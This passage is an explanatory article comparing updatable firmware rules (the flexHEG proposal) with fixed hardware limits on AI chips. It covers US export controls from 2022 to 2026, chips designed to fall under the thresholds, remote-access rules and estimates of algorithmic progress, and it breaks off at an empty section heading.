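# Updatable rules versus fixed hardware limits on AI chips

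## Fixed limits and updatable rules on AI chips

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence at very high speed. Several governments and research groups have looked for ways to build restrictions on use into the chips, broadly either as fixed hardware limits or as updatable rules. A fixed hardware limit is a restriction that the maker sets during design or manufacture and that nobody can change after the sale, such as a cap on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. An updatable rule is a restriction or reporting requirement that authorised parties can change after the sale. It is held in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has argued for updatable rules, mostly with future agreements between states in mind. There are no reports of anyone deploying a chip with their full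 design. Some parts of the design exist in other products, and the rest exists only as proposals and estimates.

### Why governments look to the chips

Developers train an AI model by starting with random internal numbers, called weights, and adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes data. The model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use 10^26 FLOP as an example of a cap on a training run. They put the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at roughly 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would take about two months without a pause. Real runs take longer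 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Training at this scale therefore requires thousands of chips, which can't be copied the way an algorithm or a dataset can. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call AI chips a "natural node" for governance because developers need them in huge quantities and very few companies can supply them. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control, adds that data centres and their power sources are physical and visible, which makes computing easier to monitor than most other parts of AI development. Training compute is also a rough indicator of what a model can do, so regulators in Europe and the United States have written FLOP figures into their rules.

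Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that smugglers have diverted hundreds of thousands of them anyway, and American policymakers have grown more interested in chips that can help establish their own location. Agreements between rival states are harder to verify. Inside one country, a regulator can ask a cloud company how customers use its chips. Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no intermediary they would both trust with such detailed information about their AI programmes. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the chip itself to produce the evidence.

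### Signed updates and attestation

Both the evidence and the updates use digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from a file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signer approved exactly that file. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails.

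In a signed firmware update, the signer computes a hash (a fingerprint) of the new firmware and signs it. The chip's owner then loads the file. The chip recomputes the hash, checks the signature against a public key stored in its own memory, and installs the firmware only if the signature is valid for that hash. Many devices already do this, with the manufacturer as the only signer. Secure Boot keeps the device from running firmware that lacks a valid signature, and rollback protection blocks any version older than a number held in secure memory. An updatable rule needs rollback protection as much as Secure Boot, because otherwise the owner could reinstall older, more lenient firmware.

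With attestation, the device itself holds the private key and signs a statement about its identity, firmware or activity, which an outsider can check. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this, meant to assure customers that a machine handling their data is configured as its operator claims. Attestation lets an owner prove what a chip did but doesn't by itself prevent anything, so someone else has to decide what to do if the proof is missing or shows something unwelcome.

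Current American policy does not clearly favour either fixed limits or updatable rules. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, under which such a mechanism can rely on software, firmware, hardware, physical measures or on-site audits. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (The Indian Express) reports that a draft export rule seen by Reuters would make it easier to sell small batches of chips if the buyer agreed to run software that stops the chips from being linked into a large cluster, a limit that is not built into the silicon.

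### Three things that "fixed" can mean

People use "fixed" to describe three different properties of a chip. The mechanism is fixed if nobody can change what the chip can check. The threshold is fixed if nobody can change the value that the check applies. The authority is fixed if nobody can change who may alter the mechanism or the threshold. A chip can be fixed in any one of these respects and changeable in the others.

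Suppose a group of states caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Because a model is trained across thousands of chips, the chips have to pass their operation counts along with their data. The simplest device, a counter that stops each chip after a set number of operations, would measure only that chip's lifetime work. The chips must also avoid counting the same operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. But if each chip kept a single running total, the first would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this error by giving each contributing chip its own entry in a list that travels with the data.

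A manufacturer could put all of this into unchangeable circuitry, with the 10^26 threshold in read-only memory. The mechanism, the number and the authority would then all be fixed, and states that later wanted 10^25 or 10^27 would have to wait for new chips. Alternatively, the manufacturer could keep the same circuitry but store the threshold in a file that it can replace with a signed update. The number could then change, but the mechanism would stay fixed because the chip would still only count arithmetic operations, and no update could make it check whether the developer had run a safety test before continuing. The authority would also stay fixed, since the chip would accept only the manufacturer's key.

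Replacing the circuitry with a small programmable processor makes the mechanism updatable as well. An update could add the safety test, or set a different cap for a riskier training method. The factory wiring still sets a limit, because new software cannot give the processor data that the wiring does not reach. If the chip accepts updates only from three named states, the authority over it also stays fixed, and a fourth state cannot join however programmable the rest of the chip is. The authority can change only if an update can replace the list of signers.

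Designers can also make part of an updatable system permanent. States worried about future misuse might want a minimum level that no later update could push the cap below. Petrie and Aarne point out that this requires some unmodifiable structure in the checking logic and removes some of the flexibility the design is meant to provide.

A static threshold is a number in a rule that stays the same until someone amends it. Any of these designs can include one, and so can a statute with no chip involved. A legislature can amend its number whenever it has the votes, but whether the amendment affects chips already in data centres depends on how their makers built them.

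### The flexHEG proposal

The best-developed proposal for opening all three is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that would enforce an internationally agreed and updatable set of rules by itself, free of software bugs and secure against physical attack. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict what later rules could contain, so that no update could turn the device into a surveillance tool.

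The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) set two requirements that, in its view, separated flexHEG from other proposals for governing computing power. Any workable way around the check, even sophisticated tampering, must leave the device permanently useless, and decision-makers must have maximum flexibility "without retooling the hardware". The memo optimistically predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. A longer interim report by Petrie and three colleagues, dated 23 August 2024, described the architecture in more detail. They also announced a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, but cautioned that it would not meet all of their security requirements.

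Dalrymple (2025) gave his own specification in a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*. He wants authorities to be able to update the rules perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an AI emergency, and he wants the update procedure to be updatable too. The fullest account is a three-part report dated April 2025, commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Two of the four authors, including Dalrymple, had listed ARIA as their affiliation in the interim report. The first part is an overview that loosens the original concept, parts of which the authors had come to think infeasible. The second covers the engineering. The third, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties. All versions share two pieces of hardware.

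The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that monitors what an AI chip does and can report on it or block it. Ideally it sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so that data and instructions have to pass through it. It can encrypt what leaves the chip, sign a certificate that a training run stayed under a cap without disclosing the exact figure, or stop a computation that breaks the rules. It also receives and checks the updates. It need not match the AI chip's speed, since it could verify declared work by recomputing a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep pace with one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the whole chip's speed. They want its design to be open source, so that states that distrust the manufacturer can inspect it. Designers could place it on the AI chip, beside it, or in the network card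 that connects each server to the others. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising spot for an outside developer.

The secure enclosure is a physical casing around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor that detects tampering and responds by erasing secrets or disabling the chip. In one version, a fine conductive mesh runs through the walls, and sensors detect the change in its electrical properties when someone cuts or drills it. The enclosure can even send a destructive voltage through the chip. If states only want proof of past use, the casing only has to show signs of tampering at the next inspection. If they want assurance about future use, it has to disable the chip before an intruder can reach the rules. Companies already sell small security modules with such casings, and Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the four devices that held the top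 American security rating when they wrote. Unlike those modules, a leading AI chip has to shed up to 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne also think that a state's intelligence services could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that they cannot estimate.

### The case in six premises

None of the flexHEG documents sets out its argument as a numbered list, but the case for updatable rules comes down to six claims.

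1. Nobody can yet write the right rules. Petrie and colleagues, in the interim report, call it a perennial problem of technology governance that people cannot predict which rules they will need. Aarne and Petrie expect a fuller understanding of the risks from advanced AI only once those risks begin to appear.

2. Fixed thresholds go out of date. The main reason is algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. A cap that stops a dangerous model this year may let an equally dangerous one through a few years later.

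3. Authorised parties can give new rules to a chip already in use. They would do it with signed firmware, and the chip would stop working if its owner did not install the current version. Petrie and colleagues suggest an interval of about three months. An approver, in what follows, is a party such as a state whose signature an update needs before it takes effect.

4. Hardware takes years to spread, so it has to come first. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the new parts to all leading chip designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for the most advanced AI work. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. The first range is their own rough guess, and the second rests on sales trends that may not last.

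5. The same chips can serve later agreements. The chips sold and in use at a given time, the installed base, would carry the mechanism into negotiations that have not begun. Dalrymple imagines one state or a few setting the rules at the start and others joining later, with no new batch of hardware.

6. The gains outweigh the added trust and complexity. An updatable chip gives power to whoever controls the updates, and it has more parts that can fail or come under attack than a chip with a limit built in.

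The argument depends heavily on the third claim. If updates cannot reliably reach chips whose owner is unwilling, there is little reason to install the hardware years before any rules exist. The chips would also be of little use for enforcing new terms in a later treaty, though they could still report on their own use. Even if the first two claims are true, the conclusion could be false, because states might do better with crude limits that they replace with each generation of chips.

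### Who makes the case, and who disputes it

The main advocates are James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple, who wrote the flexHEG reports. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, hosts the memo and the interim report on his website. Others want controls on chips without committing to this design. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses a working paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that compares AI chips to weapons of mass destruction and argues for tight control over them.

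Some critics argue that if algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability, it will make any limit stated in FLOP ineffective, whether or not the limit can be updated. Aarne and Petrie accept the trend but disagree that it rules out such limits, because the same advances help those with the most compute build still stronger models. They argue that an agreement therefore only has to govern the moving frontier and does not have to keep a particular capability out of reach forever.

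Other objections concern trust. Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept chips that the United States could track and switch off from a distance. The flexHEG proposal would have several states approve each rule, partly to address such fears. War on the Rocks makes a more general argument from the history of arms control. In 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not technical findings. On this view, any added assurance about AI training may also expose something of strategic value, so better verification can make agreement harder. The argument is about monitoring in general, but it applies directly to a device whose selling point is that its owners and their rivals can keep adding things for it to check.

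In the overview, Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find flexHEG excessive for the problems AI poses today, and others to think the danger is so close that the hardware cannot arrive in time. They concede that either group may be right. They also allow that states with enough trust in one another could rely on inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work instead of the chips.

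## How fixed limits on AI chips have fared since 2022

Governments have tried fixed limits on AI chips at scale only once, through American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, publishes a static threshold. Shipping a chip above that threshold to China requires a licence, which BIS normally refused until 2025. Chipmakers responded by building slower versions that fell just below the threshold, and the slowdown in these chips is a fixed hardware limit.

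BIS has revised its limits several times since 2022. Sometimes the threshold was too high or too low. In other cases, the rule measured a property of the chip that vendors could reduce with little loss, or it did not cover the buyers or uses that mattered.

### The 2022 cap on link speed

BIS released the first limits on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if its processing speed reached 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total. Processing speed was counted as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Link speed matters because chips that train a model together constantly exchange partial results. The rule also covered chips that users could program up to these levels, so a vendor that slowed a chip to stay outside the rule had to make the change permanent.

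Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400, and said that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it did the same to the H100, whose links ran at 900 gigabytes a second, and sold the result as the H800. Both chips kept their full speed in the arithmetic that AI training uses, since the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

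The slower links made training harder but did not prevent it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers made up for part of the lost speed in software and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 main computing units to manage traffic between chips.

The metric failed here, and BIS took about a year to correct it. It released a new rule on 17 October 2023, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) lists as effective on 17 November. New sales of the A800 and H800 to China stopped, but the chips already in Chinese data centres kept working at full speed. V3 came out more than a year after BIS cut off sales of the chip it was trained on.

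### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS dropped the condition on links in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It kept the 4,800 threshold, formally named the measure behind it total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density.

A chip's TPP is twice the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the operation. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the doubling counts these as two operations. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a vendor gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

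Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 mm², so its performance density is 19.4.

A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test catches small chips. If a vendor cut the H100 design into quarters and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a customer could order four. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a licence. BIS also let exporters ship a lower tier of chips after notifying the government. That tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

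The table gives Nvidia's specifications for the main chips involved, with TPP and density calculated from them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
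| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

Even Aarne and Petrie write that this revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. They take it as a proof of concept that regulators can define an AI chip well enough to govern it, even if the definition is imperfect. They are right about the chips that developers wanted most for large training runs. No vendor has since found a way to sell China a chip of the H100's class without a licence.

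### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It has the same area of silicon as the H100, but most of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points short of the lower tier, and its density of 2.9 is also just under the threshold. Since BIS no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has.

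Fast memory helps most when a finished model is answering users. The model writes its reply one word fragment at a time, and the chip must read through the model's weights for each fragment, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving customers. BIS had a sound measure of arithmetic speed but did not measure memory speed.

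This gap lasted almost 17 months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia disclosed a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement, and the buyers kept those chips.

The government imposed the new requirement by notifying the company directly, without first publishing a revised rule. This matters for the comparison with updatable chips because it means an agency can stop new sales within days once it decides to. Noticing the problem and reaching that decision took longer. The episode also qualifies the credit that Aarne and Petrie give the 2023 definition, since their report is dated April 2025, the same month the government concluded that a chip outside the definition was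 too useful to sell freely.

### Reversals on the H20 and H200

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026. Exporters could ask for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the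 vendor shipped to American customers. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit existing products.

The new rule fixed the metric by adding memory bandwidth to the test. But the increase from 4,800 to 21,000 reflected a change in what the government thought China should be able to buy, not a technical correction. The change had little commercial effect at first. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 listed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May, and Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

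Congress may now write a fixed limit into law. Eastland reported in Bloomberg in December 2026 that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Lawmakers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act.

These policy swings make it harder to claim that updatable chips would have done better. If the H20 had carried updatable rules controlled by Washington, a buyer might have lost the use of its chips in April 2025 and regained it in July. Because the limits were fixed, Chinese companies that bought H20s in 2024 knew their chips' capabilities would not change.

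### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

The longest-lasting gap was in the rules' scope, and exploiting it required no change to a chip's design. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent time on one in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention selling that entity computing time. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

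A worldwide licensing scheme nearly replaced this arrangement. BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. Eighteen months later, in mid-November 2026, BIS released a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, about three years after the rule whose gap it was meant to close.

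The new limit applies to data centres in any country that provide computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of states under American arms embargo that includes China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is required once such companies have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips involved. At 15,832 TPP each, about 758 H100s would reach that threshold, which agrees with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) credits to TechCrunch. Running continuously at full speed, those chips would need about two years to reach Petrie and Aarne's example cap of 10^26 operations.

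An aggregate limit should stay effective longer than a limit per chip. Roughly 300 Blackwell chips or 750 H100s reach the limit of 12,000,000, so a data centre that moves to newer hardware is allowed no more computing capacity, and BIS does not have to edit the rule for each new product. Splitting the chips across several sites does not raise the limit either, because capacity at "linked data centers" that share work counts together. The limit is static, however, so BIS will have to decide when better training methods have made it too high.

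The rule also covers chips already installed, which no earlier revision had done in this way. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that sales to companies based in listed countries needed a licence wherever the chips were going. But its guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under the November rule, an operator that begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought the chips lawfully years before. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

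BIS also claimed that part of this was already law. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's position that the older control had always covered data centres where a company from a listed country used more than half of the computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable.

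A government can change the rules for a chip after the sale, without touching its firmware, by placing duties on the owner. The owner has to be someone the government can punish. A data centre in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips next year has good reason to comply, but a company in China that already has its H800s and expects no more has very little. Compliance also depends on paperwork, because the chips themselves don't send back any data. Exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, and according to National Law Review, they must treat a refusal to supply enough information as a red flag to resolve before shipping.

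### Smuggling is a different problem

A better threshold does nothing to stop smuggling, which, unlike designing chips around the threshold, is already illegal. The H100 has been above the limit since the first rule, so refining TPP would not change the legal status of a smuggled H100. Tightening the limits may even increase smuggling, because each chip that moves above the limit becomes another product that buyers can get only on the black market.

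Tavenner puts the number of diverted chips in the hundreds of thousands, which suggests that smuggling has undermined the controls at least as seriously as the H20 did, though there is no agreed count to compare. In one prominent case, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted firms on 23 November 2026.

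The remedies for smuggling are customer checks, inspections and location tracking. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for government audits. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had previously called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

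This distinction limits what anyone can conclude from the leaks since 2022. Advocates of updatable rules can fairly cite the A800, the H800 and the H20 as cases where the threshold went out of date. Smuggled H100s support the case for updatable chips only if updates could make a smuggled chip less useful, which depends on whether the chip stops working without them.

### The fixed set

The limits so far have all measured how powerful a chip is or how much computing a customer can use. Another approach is to limit how many chips can work together. When BIS published its October 2023 rule, it asked for technical ways for chipmakers to stop buyers from combining large numbers of advanced chips to train powerful models, so that it could exempt some of those chips from the controls. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, responded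 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which proposed two devices. Offline licensing would make a chip stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. The fixed set is probably the strongest fixed limit anyone has proposed.

In a fixed set, a chip can communicate at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. One way to build this would be to give each chip a secret key and a permanent list of its partners. When two chips connect, each proves its identity to the other with a signature. If each is on the other's list, the link runs at full speed. Otherwise it runs far too slowly for training.

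As a rough calculation, suppose a developer is training a model with 70 billion weights, and the chips have to exchange two bytes per weight, or 140 gigabytes, after every step. The exchange takes about 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second and 140 seconds at one gigabyte a second. Over 100,000 steps, the slower links would add more than five months of waiting. Real training systems divide the work in more complicated ways, but they all have to move a lot of data between chips.

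A fixed set should remain effective longer than the 2022 cap on link speed because it limits how many chips a buyer can connect. The cap only made each link somewhat slower, so DeepSeek could link 2,048 chips and recover some of the lost speed with better software. If a fixed set has 256 chips, adding 5,000 chips from other sets does not make it any bigger. The fixed set also burdens honest customers less. A hospital or university that needs 64 chips can have them at full speed, whereas the A800 was slower for everyone who linked several together. The limit would also still work, at least in part, if chips were smuggled, because a smuggler who gathers chips from many small buyers ends up with many small groups.

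The proposal has weaknesses too, and some of them look like the problems BIS has already met.

- The number still goes out of date for new sales. A set of 256 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 4 million, and the same number of Blackwells has about 10 million. Regulators would have to shrink the set with each generation.
- Developers are working on training methods that communicate less often, and these would lose less from slow links. Aarne and Petrie see significant uncertainty about training across several data centres, though they doubt that anyone will ever train leading models on scattered home computers.
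- Some important work needs little traffic between groups. A company can serve millions of users, or generate practice problems for its next model, on hundreds of separate sets.
- Chips fail. If the list of partners is truly permanent, the operator cannot replace a broken chip. If the manufacturer can sign a new list, the limit is no longer completely fixed, and everything depends on how carefully the manufacturer uses that power.
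- Large customers abroad need large clusters, and chips sold to them would have large sets or none. Anyone who diverted a whole cluster of that kind would get a working one.

None of these objections is decisive if the aim is to let small buyers have advanced chips while making big clusters hard to assemble. The draft US export rule on small sales is based on much the same idea.

### New sales and chips already sold

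The fixed limits, once corrected, have worked reasonably well for new sales. The 2023 rule ended the A800 and H800 trade, and the 2025 notice stopped H20 sales until the government allowed them again. Vendors will keep building products just under each threshold, but some of the performance loss is real. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP. Annual reviews of the metrics could probably have kept each gap to a year or less. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the press expected BIS to conduct such reviews in 2023.

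The longest delay, over rented chips, was mainly political. BIS knew long before it acted that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and WilmerHale points to a split within the government over whether to issue the November rule at all. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to publish it. Firmware that could accept a new rule within a day would not have shortened that dispute.

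Tightening the fixed limits did not affect chips already sold. Chinese companies still own the A800s, H800s and H20s that they bought legally, and those chips perform as they did when sold. This part of the record most favours updatable rules, but the advantage is conditional. To slow down the H800s in October 2023, Washington would have needed Chinese owners to install an update written against their own interests, or chips that stopped working without it. The H800 sold partly because nobody could change it afterwards, and few Chinese companies would have bought a chip if they had known that Washington alone controlled its updates.

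Older chips also become less important as faster ones appear, but only slowly. An H800 still has more than three times the TPP of BIS's original threshold. Aarne and Petrie expect the same difficulty with their own scheme. If states one day required updatable devices on all new AI chips, many older chips without them would remain. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a census of those chips, inspections, and recalls to retrofit some of them.

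Their scheme would also need a static threshold. States would have to agree on a written definition of which chips are powerful enough to require the device, in much the same terms as BIS uses now. An update to the chips cannot enforce that threshold because, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, no hardware mechanism would stop a country with its own chip factories from making chips without the device. Governments would therefore have to keep renegotiating the threshold for as long as the agreement lasted.

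## Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Nvidia got under the export limits by redesigning its chips. Algorithmic progress alone can make a threshold on training compute less effective. The second premise of the case for updatable rules depends on this effect.

The example cap of 10^26 operations matches a threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that level to the federal government, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

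### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves. If a new method matches an older one's test score with a third of the operations, the gain is threefold. But developers have improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so researchers can't tell from a better score alone which of the two produced it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two statistically. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on three standard collections of text, where the score records how well a model predicts the next word. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and the amount of text D in its training data:

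L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The researchers then added yearly growth rates, so that each weight and each word counts for more in a later model, and fitted those rates to the 231 models. Since training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, the rates for weights and data combine into one rate for compute.

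"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and historically largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods. Parker Whitfill later argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

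Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round a different problem, which is that AI tests become too easy within a year or two. Working at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind, they combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

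C = k log F + b

Capability can be modeled as C = k log F + b, where F is compute, k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes that shared one recipe, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which lets log F fall by 0.297/0.168 a year with C unchanged. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

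Because the calculation divides by k, a small error in k makes a large difference to the estimated gain. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of a factor of 4 per year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a factor of 20. Allowing for statistical error, the full range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year. The estimate uses only twelve models, which is little evidence for a number that a treaty might depend on.

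A third method is much simpler. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it, which the researcher calls catch-up progress. For each of a series of score levels, the researcher listed the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. By a weighted average of the slopes, the compute needed fell by a factor of 57 a year. By the median, it fell by a factor of 16.

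The trend lines for individual score levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and a critic in the comments called the method unreliable for that reason. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models whose developers had made up for weak methods with huge amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The researcher reran the analysis without them and got 44 times a year, with the median still at 16, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections remained, such as the possibility that developers tune newer models to the tests. Still, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall in compute over the following year for one score level, not far from the 20-fold fall that the researcher expected. The researcher's 80 percent interval for catch-up progress is 2 to 200 times a year.

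Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model used about a tenth as much training compute and did better on the tests.

The latest general survey is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written by a co-author of the 2024 estimate. His best guess for algorithmic progress is 10 times a year, including gains from the training that follows pretraining, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, based on the falling price of running models of a given ability, after allowing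 for cheaper hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still builds on the 2024 figure of 8.4 months, along with a similar figure for image recognition and the estimate from prices. Researchers have become less confident about the rate since 2024, and their central estimates have mostly gone up.

### The erosion formula

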